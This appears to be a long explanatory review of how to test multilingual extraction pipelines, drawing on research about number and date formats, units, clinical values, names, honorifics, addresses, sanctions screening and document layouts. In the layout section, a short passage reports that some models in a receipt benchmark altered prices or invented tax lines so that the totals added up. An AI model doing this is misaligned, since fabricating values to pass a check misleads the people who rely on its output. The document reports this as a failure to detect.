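|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Rules in the prompt | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| Post-editing by a program | 26.9% | 28.4% |

Naming the locale made little difference on average. The rules helped a little, but the gain in the first column isn't statistically significant. Its p-value of 0.0106 is above Kaye's threshold of 0.0083, although Kaye calls the gain significant in both columns. The averages also include the date scores, which can't show whether a model swapped the day and month.

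The rules mainly helped some of the weaker models. SalamandraTA-2B's score for numbers translated into German rose from 22.0% to 31.0%. Qwen3-4B, the best of the five, scored 92.2% without the rules and 91.7% with them, and TowerInstruct-7B fell from 74.0% to 67.8%. When Kaye both named the locale and gave the rules, Qwen3-4B's score for numbers translated into English dropped from 88.7% to 79.1%. One of the rules oddly allowed an apostrophe as a thousands separator in English.

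The program did worse than the models, which is surprising because programs are good at applying fixed rules. Part of the explanation is that, according to Kaye's published prompts, the program relied on the language model to list the values in each sentence, and code can convert a value reliably only if the model extracts it correctly. Two of the five models scored only 2–5% with this method. The other three averaged 43%, well below the 66% they reached by translating directly.

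The two failing models kept producing a sentence about releasing results on Tuesday 23 July at 2:30 pm. Kaye describes the sentence as unrelated to the prompt, but it is almost the same as the worked example in the extraction prompt. Values from an example can therefore end up in the output as if they came from the document. To detect this, a tester can put an amount that no real document would contain, such as 98.765,43, in the example and search the database for it.

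Examples can also change how the model reads a number. In the separator experiment, the examples always had the same style as the question, but developers of a pipeline that serves many countries don't know the style in advance. An Italian example might lead the model to read 1.234 kg on a Mexican delivery note as more than a tonne. Neither study tested this, but a tester can run the same ambiguous number with an Italian example and with an American one, then compare the results.

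### Converting between units

CAPRI, the conversation test described earlier, measured which unit a model chooses. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number is right when the prompt specifies the unit. The researchers asked seven open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse families, all now old, for national income per person, food prices and distances between cities. A question might ask for Germany's income per person in Eritrean nakfa.

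Each answer lost points in proportion to its error, up to a maximum of 100%:

score = 100 × (1 − average of min(|p − y| / y, 1))

Here p is the model's answer and y is the true value, so a score of 76 means an average error of 24%. The table gives the average for the seven models.

| Question | Usual unit | Other units |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | US dollar: 62.5 | Euro: 53.1; pound sterling: 46.8; Sudanese pound: 0.9 |
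| Food prices in countries that use kilograms | Kilogram: 41.8 | Pound: 25.5; Chinese jin: 19.4 |
| Food prices in the United States | Pound: 66.2 | Kilogram: 56.8; troy pound: 36.6 |
| Distances in Germany, Russia, China and Japan | Kilometre: 63.8 | Mile: 54.9; Chinese li: 44.7; Japanese ken: 1.0 |
| Distances in the United States | Mile: 78.6 | Kilometre: 77.7; Chinese li: 47.3 |

Asking questions in the country's language did not remove the gap. In Korean, Llama 3.3 70B still scored 38 points lower in won than in dollars.

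The scores are only a rough guide to how well a model handles different units. For food prices in kilogram countries, the models did better with the peittha, a Burmese unit of about 1.63 kg, than with the pound. The scoring formula may explain this. If a model ignores the unit and gives the price per kilogram, its answer is 39% too low for a peittha, which can still score 61, but 120% too high for a pound, which scores zero.

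Reasoning closed most of the gap for models of at least 70 billion parameters. Without it, their scores in other currencies were 72% lower than in dollars. When they explained their steps first, they matched the dollar score, usually by recalling the amount in dollars and then converting it. The longer answers raised the cost by about 300% for currencies and about 200% for weights and lengths. Even with reasoning, smaller models scored 44% lower in other currencies than in dollars.

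The models had to recall these facts from memory, whereas an invoice or medical record states the value, so the scores don't measure error rates for extraction. They do suggest a simpler pipeline design, in which the model copies the number and its unit into separate fields and ordinary code does the conversion, using the exchange rate for the right day if the unit is a currency.

### Clinical units

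Hospitals in different countries report the same blood test in different units. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is an example. American laboratories usually report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and British ones in micromoles per litre (µmol/L). One micromole of creatinine weighs 113.12 micrograms, so a result of 134 µmol/L converts like this:

134 × 113.12 = 15,158 µg/L = 15.158 mg/L ≈ 1.5 mg/dL

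If a pipeline copies 134 into a field that expects mg/dL, the value is 88 times too high. The effect appears when another program uses it. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, which doctors use to adjust drug doses, estimates how much blood a man's kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For a 60-year-old man who weighs 72 kg, the correct creatinine value gives about 53 mL/min, a moderate reduction in kidney function. The wrong value gives 0.6 mL/min, which would mean the kidneys had almost stopped working.

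A range check would catch this error, because 134 mg/dL is far above any level doctors see. Other unit errors produce believable results. A blood glucose of 30 is dangerously high in mmol/L and dangerously low in mg/dL, and the two conditions need opposite treatments. Haemoglobin of 8.5 is normal in mmol/L, the unit Dutch laboratories use, but indicates anaemia in g/dL.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, use the creatinine mistake as an example of a unit error in medical calculations by language models. They re-marked MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which models calculate clinical scores from patient notes. GPT-4o scored 62.7% under the original marking, which accepted any final answer within 5% of the correct one, and 43.6% when every step had to be right.

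The researchers also counted the unit-conversion errors that Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, made on the 940 cases left after they removed faulty ones.

| Help given to the model | Unit-conversion errors |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 204 |
| Code to do the arithmetic | 181 |
| The correct formula | 107 |
| The formula and code | 83 |
| One worked example | 82 |

Code alone removed only 11% of the errors. A program calculates exactly with whatever number it receives, so its answer is still wrong if nobody has converted the 134. Supplying the formula nearly halved the errors, perhaps because it specified which units to use. A single worked example reduced this kind of error as much as the formula and code together, which fits the separator results.

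The counts are approximate because another language model labelled the errors. Wang and colleagues compared its labels with those of medical experts for several kinds of error but do not report the agreement for unit conversion. The error categories also overlap, so treating µmol/L as mg/dL can count as either extracting the wrong value or failing to convert it.

The answer key also had unit errors. For one heart measurement, the questions specified seconds but the key used milliseconds, so the researchers removed every case with that measurement. A tester who builds a key for clinical fields should store the unit next to each value and have a second person check both.

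### Number and unit cases to include in a test

Where the table gives no other cue, the document should contain nothing that points to a country.

| Case | What the document contains | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 1.234 kg | Undecidable |
| Another number settles it | 1.234 kg and 56,70 kg | 1234 kg and 56.7 kg |
| Addition settles it | Net 1.000, tax 220, total 1.220 | 1000, 220 and 1220 |
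| Multiplication does not settle it | 3 boxes of 1.234 kg, total 3.702 kg | Undecidable |
| Three real decimal places | Petrol at 1,759 euros a litre, from Milan | 1.759 euros |
| One language, two countries | 1,234 kg on Spanish delivery notes from Madrid and from Mexico City | 1.234 kg and 1234 kg |
| Two decimal signs in one document | 12,5 kg for CHF 48.50, from Geneva | 12.5 kg and 48.5 francs |
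| Scale in the heading | 1,234.56 under "₹ in lakhs" | 123456000 rupees |
| Ten-thousands | 1億2000万円 | 120000000 yen |
| Two meanings of "billion" | 1,5 Billionen Euro and 1,5 Mrd. Euro, from Berlin | 1500000000000 and 1500000000 euros |
| Digits that resemble others | ৪৭ on a Bengali form | 47 |
| Unit in the heading | Creatinine 134 under "µmol/L", for a field in mg/dL | 1.5 mg/dL |
| Missing unit | Glucose 30 | Undecidable |

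## Checking names, honorifics and addresses

A month value of 13 or a total that doesn't add up can expose a misread date or number, but names have no similar check because almost any word can be a family name.

Many databases have one field for the first name and another for the last name. This design assumes that everyone has a given name followed by one family name, but many people don't.

Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Hungarian people put the family name first in their own languages. In English, some of them reverse the order and others keep it. The family name in Kim Min-jun is easy to spot in either order. But on an English-language form with no other cue, either word in Yang Li could be the family name, because both are common Chinese family names and both occur as given names. Capitals (YANG Li) or a comma (Li, Yang) can show which one it is. The usual order can also change.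 Since 2020 the Japanese government has put family names first in its English documents, where it used to put them last.

Spanish speakers usually have two surnames, traditionally the father's and then the mother's, and often use only the first, so Ana García López is Ms García. Brazilians usually put the mother's surname first, so João Silva Santos is more likely to be Mr Santos. A rule that takes the last word as the main surname would probably get João's name right but would call Ana Ms López.

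Some names contain a patronymic, which is formed from the father's given name. The Icelander Jón Einarsson is Einar's son, and his sister's last name is Einarsdóttir. Many Indonesians have only one name. Particles such as the Dutch "van den" belong to the surname but don't always count in sorting, so a Dutch phone book lists Van den Berg under B and a Belgian one lists it under V. Transliteration, which rewrites a name in another script, can produce several spellings, so the same Russian woman can be Yulia, Julia or Iuliia in different documents.

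The table shows what happens to three names if a program puts the last word in the last-name field and everything else in the first-name field.

| Name | First name | Last name | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana García López, Spain | Ana García | López | A search for García, the surname she uses, fails |
| Siti Aishah binti Hamid, Malaysia | Siti Aishah binti | Hamid | Hamid is her father's given name, and "binti" means "daughter of" |
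| Suharto, Indonesia | Empty | Suharto | A schema that requires both fields rejects the record or pushes the model to invent a first name |

American visas show FNU, for "first name unknown", in the given-name field when the holder has only one name. Someone who copies the visa into another database can create a customer called Fnu. A safer schema stores the full name exactly as written and includes an optional family-name field.

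### What a fixed schema assumes

*A System for Name and Address Parsing with Large Language Models* (Tarannum, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which Claude 4.0 Sonnet, now an old model, turns free text into 17 fields. These include a first, middle and last name, a two-letter US state code, and a ZIP code of five or nine digits. A program then checks the output against a set of rules.

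The researchers collected 1,500 records: 400 American, 300 Puerto Rican, 300 from other countries and languages, and 500 synthetic ones that imitated messy or incomplete input. They report that 99.8% of rows were right in every field but don't break the result down by country. Puerto Ricans commonly have two surnames, and the schema has no field for the second. The answer key must therefore have forced such names into the American fields, so a model could match the key perfectly and still misfile the name.

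Other figures in the paper contradict the 99.8%. The apartment number alone was right 99.3% of the time, and a whole row can't be right more often than one of its fields. The accuracy figures for high, medium and low confidence average 99.1%, which is below the 99.34% the paper gives for an older parser without a language model.

American address rules could damage the Milan supplier's correct address. It might end in "20121 Milano MI", where MI stands for the province of Milan. MI is also the code for Michigan, and 20121 is a ZIP code in Virginia, so both values have the required format. Another rule compares the ZIP code with the state. Given 02139 and California, it flags an error and suggests Massachusetts. The published rules do not limit this check to US addresses, so it could suggest Virginia for the Milan address.

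Japanese addresses run from large to small, starting with the postcode and prefecture and ending with the building and the recipient. The Tokyo government's headquarters is at 〒163-8001 東京都新宿区西新宿2-8-1. In English the order reverses, to 2-8-1 Nishi-Shinjuku, Shinjuku-ku, Tokyo 163-8001, but 2-8-1 stays as it is. Those numbers mean building 1 in block 8 of the second part of the Nishi-Shinjuku district.

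Most Japanese streets have no name, so nothing in this address belongs in the street-name field. Under the rules of Tarannum and colleagues, a street number without a street name goes to a person for review, and a seven-digit postcode doesn't fit the schema, so both problems are visible. But the model could enter Nishi-Shinjuku as the street name. The entry would then satisfy the street-name rule, and the record would contain a street that doesn't exist.

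### How a model learned the wrong name order

In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, Graehl (2026) traced a model's name-order error to its source. The model finds personal information in many languages so that other software can remove it. It is an encoder, which labels pieces of text instead of writing an answer, so its error rates don't apply to chatbots.

Graehl's pipeline created training examples by translating text with placeholders for a given name and a family name, then filling the placeholders with generated names. Translations into Korean often kept the English order. As a result, the family name came first in only 3.7% of the training names, compared with 87.8% of the names in the evaluation texts. The trained model labelled 65 of 79 Korean family names as given names. A test set built the same way would have hidden the fault, because its Korean names would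 also have been in English order.

This mistake does little harm in redaction, since the software removes both parts of the name. In a customer database, the same mistake would put Kim in the given name field.

Graehl then moved the family name to the front in the affected Chinese, Japanese and Korean examples and retrained the model. The comparison uses F1, which combines precision (the share of the items the model finds that are correct) and recall (the share of the real items that it finds).

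F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a set of documents contains 100 names and a model marks 80 passages as names, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 67%.

Across three pairs of training runs, the repair raised F1 by 1.4 to 1.9 points, averaged over seven languages. This score counts a correctly marked passage even if its label is wrong, so it doesn't measure whether the model still swaps given and family names. A stricter score that also requires the right label rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points. Japanese improved most, but the effect on Korean varied from run to run, so the experiment doesn't establish that the repair fixed the errors with Korean surnames that had exposed the problem.

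The training data also had no dates in the usual Korean form, such as 2026년 4월 3일, though 85% of the Korean dates in the evaluation texts used it. Adding such dates raised the Korean F1 by 4.4 to 7.5 points.

Tokenisation can make names, like dates, harder to split. Chinese and Japanese writers usually leave no space between the family name and the given name, so a single token can contain the end of one name and the start of the other. Graehl added a small component that can move the edge of a marked passage by one character.

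### Names that a model doesn't recognise

A model has to recognise a name before it can split it. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or syndrome. The surname Adomite, for example, is one letter away from the mineral adamite. They put the names into two-sentence texts that could be about a person or a thing, such as one in which somebody finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site.

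Most models recognised nearly all of 200 popular American first names, but their recall was 20–40% lower on unusual names. GPT-5 found 97% of the popular names, 72% of the unusual ones and 12% of names that resembled minerals. Models often left the mineral-like names out of their answers. In an extraction pipeline, the same error could leave a contact field empty or label a person as a company.

Newer models do much better. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which the researchers tested later, found 92–93% of the unusual names. The texts were also deliberately difficult. Human volunteers recognised only 66% of a selection of names that models often got wrong. A form with the label "Contact name" would make the task easier for both people and models.

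The results still suggest that test sets should include unusual names, because common ones like John and Mary would have made nearly all 12 models look reliable. Most models also classified at least 10% of the unusual names differently from one text to another, so testers should try each name in several documents.

### From a variant spelling to a decision

Banks check their customers against official sanctions lists. Software raises an alert when a customer's name resembles a listed one, and an analyst clears the alerts that evidently concern someone else. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested whether openly available language models could do the analyst's job when listed people appear under Turkish versions of their names. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, registered the hypotheses and the pass mark before running the models on the study data.

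The experiment used 7,103 entries from the UK and EU lists and 12,200 synthetic customers. Of the customers, 1,200 were listed people, with 200 for each of six ways of writing the name. The other 11,000 were not on the lists. Some shared a listed person's name but not their date of birth, and others had a listed person's date of birth and a similar surname.

The first stage used fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two spellings are. It did not use a language model. A second version added embeddings, which represent names as lists of numbers so that a program can find similar names, even in different scripts.

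| How the bank has the name | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| As on the list, or under a listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| In a different word order, or with a part missing | 100% | 100% |
| With one or two typing errors | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Cyrillic name in Turkish spelling | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Arabic name in Turkish spelling | 69.0% | 74.0% |

A Turkish bank may record a listed person named Abd al-Rahman as Abdurrahman. Fuzzy matching missed 62 of the 200 people whose Arabic names were spelled the Turkish way, so no analyst or model would have reviewed those 62.

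In the second stage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and Gemma 4 31B judged the alerts with reasoning switched off. All three are medium-sized models, weaker than the strongest of late 2026. Under a written policy, they could clear a customer only on clear evidence. They had to treat names that differed only in spelling, transliteration or word order as the same, and to tolerate small differences in the date of birth, such as a swapped day and month.

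A miss occurred when the model cleared a listed person whose own entry had raised an alert. The models missed 1.5% to 2.2% of listed people, and a simple rule that cleared a customer only if the dates of birth conflicted missed 1.8%. The models therefore passed the registered safety test, which allowed a miss rate up to two percentage points above the rule's.

Huyut then noticed that the rule shouldn't have missed anyone, because no listed customer was supposed to have a conflicting date. The program that generated the customers had given 21 of them the wrong day of birth, and excluding them changes the results.

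| Method | Listed people missed, of 1,097 | Innocent customers sent for further review, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0.6 |

No model passes the safety test on the corrected data. At the upper confidence limits, the models' miss rates are 2.5 to 3.2 points above the rule's, which exceeds the two-point margin. The models did save a lot of work, because they could distinguish between different people with similar surnames, which the date rule couldn't do.

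The miss rates also exclude people the first stage failed to find. Fuzzy matching alone missed 83 of the original 1,200 listed people. The models' own misses bring the total to between 100 and 108, or 8–9%. A bank that checked only the language model would overlook most of these failures.

The models made different errors. Gemma missed 17 people, 11 of them because it took a changed word order or a typing error for a different name. DeepSeek mostly treated small date differences as conflicts, contrary to the policy. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen judged both the name and the date compatible but still cleared the customer. A program could detect that contradiction by comparing the model's stated assessments with its decision.

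Huyut generated the name variants with rules, so real customers' names could give different rates. The experiment still shows why a name test should include the later match or decision. "Abdurrahman" correctly transcribes the customer's documents, and the failure appears only when another program searches for "Abd al-Rahman".

### Three problems with honorifics

Honorifics are titles, pronouns and verb forms that show respect. A pipeline can store a title as part of a name, or miss a polite verb that is the only sign of who a sentence is about. A model can also answer a customer at the wrong level of politeness.

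There is little evidence that honorifics cause extraction errors. The examples of titles below are invented, and the two politeness studies measure how models write, not which values they extract.

*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a name-screening system for TikTok's payment service and illustrates it with fictional customers. One customer's name, Khalid Sheikh Al-Maktoum, resembles the watch-list entry "Al Maktum, Khalid S." The system treats Sheikh as a title that the list has left out, but the "S." could stand for Sheikh, recorded as a middle name. Deleting "Sheikh" from every record would also be unsafe, because it is a family name for many people in South Asia.

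Another fictional customer is Siti Aishah binti Hamid, from the table of names above. The watch list has an Aishah Hamid, also known as Siti Hamid. The system's output includes a note that Siti can be either a title or part of a first name. A program that always removed it as a title would reduce the alias to Hamid, her father's name. The customer's date of birth is 12/05/1985 and the list has May 1985, so the two match only if the day comes first.

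Titles can also follow the name. Tarannum and colleagues' schema has one field for titles before the name, such as "Mr.", and another for suffixes after it, such as "Jr." The Japanese "-san" fits neither field well, and a model could store all of "Tanaka-san" as the surname.

The second problem arises in languages whose grammar marks respect. Koreans often leave out the subject of a sentence. If someone writes to a clinic, "I came with my grandmother", and adds 열이 나세요 ("has a fever"), the respectful ending shows that the grandmother is ill, because speakers don't use it about themselves. With the plain polite ending, 열이 나요, the patient is more likely to be the writer. A model that ignores the ending could put the fever in the wrong person's record.

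Hindi uses plural forms to show respect for one person. "Ve chikitsak hain" can mean "she is a doctor" or "they are doctors", so a model could record several people where there is one.

Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, used GPT-4o to label honorific forms in 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Bengali Wikipedia articles. Its labels agreed with human labels 93% of the time in Hindi and 85% in Bengali. Honorific forms appeared in 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones. In Hindi, the published ratios work out at about 82% for men and 68% for women. The gap was smaller in Bengali, with 88% for men and 85% for women. A missing honorific is therefore weak evidence that a Hindi sentence is about someone of lower status, especially if that person could be a woman.

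The researchers also asked six models, GPT-4o and five smaller ones, to write about people in both languages, or to write in English and then translate. All six models are now old. Translation from English is a hard test because English verbs and pronouns don't show this kind of respect, so the model has to choose a form. GPT-4o used honorifics in 56.1% of its Hindi translations when the prompt included a name.

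The paper's comparison with Wikipedia swaps the Hindi and Bengali figures. The ratios for men and women confirm that 77.9% is the Hindi figure. GPT-4o's translations were therefore about 22 points below Wikipedia, not the 30 that the paper implies. The claim that most models often use more honorifics than Wikipedia in Bengali also relies on the swapped figure.

The third problem, the wrong level of politeness, affects pipelines that write to people. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as Korean-speaking car assistants. Each prompt specified one of three speech levels, and a reply failed if even one sentence used a different level. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

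| Speech level | Typical use | Average accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hapsyo | Formal announcements, first meetings | 66% | 82% | 71% |
| Haeyo | Everyday polite conversation | 55% | 86% | 81% |
| Hae | Close friends and family | 87% | 100% | 99% |

The models often confused Korean's two polite levels, which would rarely offend anyone but can make a company sound inconsistent. Models that graded the replies made the same mistake. Korean marks the level mainly at the end of the sentence, so the researchers added a simple program that checks sentence endings. This raised the graders' average agreement with human labels from 69% to 94%. A company that sends automated messages in Korean could run a similar check before sending them.

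### Name and address cases to include in a test

Each name needs to be tested inside a document, and the tester should also include the name in its original script where there is one. If the result depends on another record, the test has to continue through the search or match step.

| Case | What the document contains | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Order without a cue | Yang Li on an English-language form | Family name undecidable |
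| Capitals settle the order | YANG Li | Family name Yang |
| One person, two orders | Kim Min-jun on one page and Min-jun Kim on another | Family name Kim on both |
| Two surnames | Ana García López, from Madrid | Surnames García López, and a search for García finds her |
| Patronymic | Siti Aishah binti Hamid | No family name; father's name Hamid |
| Single name | Suharto | One name, with nothing invented for the other field |
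| Title or family name | Sheikh Khalid Al-Maktoum and Imran Sheikh | A title in the first and a family name in the second |
| Title after the name | Tanaka-san | Family name Tanaka |
| Variant spelling | Abdurrahman, with Abd al-Rahman on a watch list | An alert for review |
| Name that resembles a thing | Adomite as the contact on an invoice | A person |
| Respectful verb | The Korean message about the grandmother's fever | The grandmother is the patient |
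| Foreign code that looks American | 20121 Milano MI | Milan, Italy |
| No street name | 〒163-8001 東京都新宿区西新宿2-8-1 | District Nishi-Shinjuku, with the street name empty |

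## Checking document layouts

A pipeline can transcribe every character on a page correctly and still put the values in the wrong fields. The figure 1.220,00 is useful only when a reader knows which label it belongs to, and the reader works that out from the layout. Layouts vary by country, as date and number formats do.

In English and most European languages, a label is usually to the left of its value or above it. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, so the label is on the right, and table columns also run right to left. An Arabic invoice normally has the item number at the far right and the line total at the far left. A program that takes the rightmost figure in each row as the total would return the item number. Japanese text can run vertically, in columns that start at the right of the page. Software that reads such a form horizontally can attach a date to the label in the next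 column.

An invoice often has several dates in the same format. German invoices normally show both the date of issue and the date of supply, and the receiving office may stamp the date of arrival on them. Any of the three could end up in a field called "invoice date".

Totals are also ambiguous because countries differ on whether prices include tax. American sellers usually quote prices without sales tax, while European shops normally have to include value-added tax in the prices they show to consumers. Japanese receipts often print prices both with and without tax.

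Official stamps and seals can hide text. Japanese companies often press their seal over the end of the company name. *Multi-Stage Field Extraction of Financial Documents with OCR and Compact Vision-Language Models* (Jin, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at OCBC, a Singapore bank, that finds the right pages in scanned company accounts by searching for keywords. The system sometimes missed a page because a stamp covered the keyword.

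Table headings show a column's year, currency and scale, and row labels distinguish similar amounts. To explain their scoring, Jin and colleagues give an example in which "other profit" of about 12.8 billion, in local currency, goes into the net profit field, even though the company had lost 423 billion. In the same example, the dividend cell for that year is blank, but new borrowing goes into the dividend field.

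### A correct transcription in the wrong field

When a consultant in Milan bills an Italian company, the company has to withhold part of the fee and pay it to the tax office as an advance on the consultant's income tax.

| Line on the invoice | Amount in euros | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Imponibile | 1.000,00 | Fee before VAT |
| IVA 22% | 220,00 | VAT |
| Totale fattura | 1.220,00 | Fee with VAT |
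| Ritenuta d'acconto 20% | −200,00 | Income tax held back |
| Netto a pagare | 1.020,00 | Amount due to the consultant |

If the model takes the net total of 1,000 as the amount due, the company pays 20 euros too little. If it takes the invoice total, the company pays 200 euros too much. It could also put 1,020 in a "net total" field because *netto* means "net", but here *netto* means after income tax, while "net total" in the schema means before VAT. In each case, the model has correctly transcribed a number from the page.

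In *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) point out that the label "total price" doesn't specify whether tax is included. Their schema has separate fields for the net total, the gross total and the amount due. A program then checks that the output has the right structure, that every value appears in the recognised text, and that the amounts add up to within 0.5%.

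The first two checks would accept every wrong reading of the Milan invoice. The third would catch a net total of 1,020, because 1,020 plus 220 is not 1,220. But it works only when every field in the sum has a value, so it can't test an output that contains only the amount due.

An arithmetic check can also be based on the wrong country's practice. On most invoices the amount due equals the gross total, but a check that always requires this would accept the wrong answer here, 1,220, and reject the right one. Even after Hemmer and colleagues corrected the labels in two collections of receipts, 3.5% and 4.5% of the documents failed at least one check, most often because the program had misread points and commas.

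Sometimes a model changes the values so that they add up. Wang and colleagues saw this in ReceiptBench, their May 2026 test on receipts and invoices. Models, particularly Gemini-3-Pro, occasionally altered the price of an item or invented a tax line to make the items match the total. Such an output would pass an arithmetic check, so the tester also has to compare each value with the page.

### Two ways to read a page

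Older pipelines use text-recognition software (OCR) to turn the page into text, and a language model then picks out the fields. Newer ones use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to read the page directly.

The OCR route keeps only the layout information that the software passes on. OCBC's software returns the position of each piece of text and a confidence score, but many pipelines pass on just the words. Suppose the foot of an invoice has the headings *Imponibile*, *Sconto* (discount), *IVA* (VAT) and *Totale*, with an amount under each except *Sconto*. The plain text then contains four headings followed by three amounts. A model that pairs them in order would record the VAT of 220 as a discount and the total of 1,220 as VAT.

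In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this loss on accuracy. They used a program to fill in 1,777 US government forms, so they knew the correct values, and gave models each form in four versions. The table shows the percentage of fields that exactly matched the answer key. All the models tested are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

| Model | Plain text | Text with columns aligned by spaces | Image | Aligned text and image |
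|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.3% | 96.5% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 88.0% | 94.4% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| InternVL3.5 1B | 53.3% | 71.3% | 28.1% | 49.8% |

Aligning the columns helped every model, and GPT-4o did better with aligned text than with the image. The smallest model did badly with images mainly because it often returned the schema instead of the values. The forms were clean, single-page, and in English, so the gains may differ on scanned invoices from other countries.

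A pipeline can also write each word's coordinates into the prompt. According to *A Survey on MLLM-based Visually Rich Document Understanding* (2025), this makes the input longer and still omits visual cues. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes a pipeline that discards the original wording by translating foreign invoices into English before it extracts the fields. If *Netto a pagare* becomes "net payable", a later step loses a cue that the invoice is Italian.

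A vision-language model receives the lines, boxes and stamps as well as the words, but it can misread characters. In *OCR or Not?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared image input with OCR text on multilingual business documents at SAP, using models from 2024 and 2025. Models given only images made more character errors but fewer errors from unclear field descriptions. Language models classified these errors, so the categories are approximate.

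Whether images or OCR text worked better depended on the model and the type of document. With supply-chain documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro had an F1 of 87.3% from images and 78.4% from OCR text. With financial documents, it did better from text, at 69.8% against 66.4%. Gemini 2.0 Pro showed the opposite pattern. A team should therefore test both inputs with its own model and documents.

### Five languages and 45 systems

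XFUND, a 2021 collection of 1,393 forms in seven languages, was an early multilingual test of form reading. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, November 2026) presents MDU, a benchmark that covers a wider range of work. It has 23,146 examples for 13 tasks, built from public documents in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The tasks include transcribing a page, answering questions about a table and listing the names, dates and places on a page.

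They tested 45 open models of 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The best, Qwen3.6 27B, averaged 69.0 out of 100, and only eight reached 65. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the only commercial model they tested, scored 65.8. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

A Qwen model wrote most of the questions and reference answers, which probably helped other Qwen models. Qwen models scored 8.7 points higher than other models of the same size on tasks scored against a reference answer, but only 2.7 points higher on two tasks scored in other ways.

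English had the highest average, 55.7, and German the lowest, 50.6. German was the weakest language for 42 of the 45 models. Larger models did better in all five languages, but the gap between a model's best and worst language stayed about the same.

| Size of model | Number of models | Average gap between best and worst language |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion parameters | 25 | 5.7 points |
| 10 to 40 billion | 16 | 4.8 points |
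| Over 40 billion | 4 | 5.2 points |

The last row is based on only four models. The gap ranged from 2.2 points for Qwen3.6 27B to 10.5 for Keye-VL 8B. A buyer can find a model with a small gap, but can't assume that a larger model will have one.

How well a model transcribed text was a poor predictor of how well it did at extraction. Three of the models below specialise in reading text from images: Nanonets-OCR-s, olmOCR-2 and dots.ocr.

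| Model | Transcribing text | Listing names, dates and places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 80.6 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Nanonets-OCR-s 3B | 81.8 | 19.7 |
| olmOCR-2 7B | 81.5 | 24.2 |
| dots.ocr 1.7B | 75.6 | 0.3 |

The dots.ocr model scored almost zero because it returned a description of the page layout regardless of the instruction. Gabburo and colleagues report that, after controlling for general ability, models that are better at transcription tend to be worse at extracting meaning. Qwen3.6 27B did well at both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, but a vendor's character accuracy is still weak evidence that its product fills in the right fields.

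MDU doesn't test normalisation, because in the extraction task models copy names and dates as they appear on the page.

### Receipts from many countries

ReceiptBench tests normalisation. Its 10,656 images include restaurant receipts, hotel bills and transport tickets. Models must rewrite three dates in ISO format and the total as a decimal number, and leave a field empty if the document doesn't contain that value. The table gives F1 scores for these four fields. None of the models is among the strongest of late 2026.

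| Model | Main test set | Non-English documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 83.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 90.9% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| The same, trained on ReceiptBench examples | 89.6% | 72.1% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning added | 93.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| The same, trained on ReceiptBench examples | 91.8% | 74.9% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning added | 94.2% | 86.2% |

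Training on the examples, 98% of which are in English, raised both Qwen models' scores on the main test set but lowered them on non-English documents. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct fields and penalised invented ones, more than reversed the loss. But the full training improved the 4B model by 18 points on the main set and by less than one point on non-English documents. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method is robust across languages, but these figures support that conclusion only for the larger model.

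The non-English scores are uncertain because the whole collection has only 213 non-English images, and the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers used all of them. If they kept to the 2,000-image test set, the scores probably come from about 40 images. If they used all 213, the trained models were tested mostly on images from their own training data.

Wang and colleagues publish no results by country, so a high overall score could hide errors on receipts from day-first countries.

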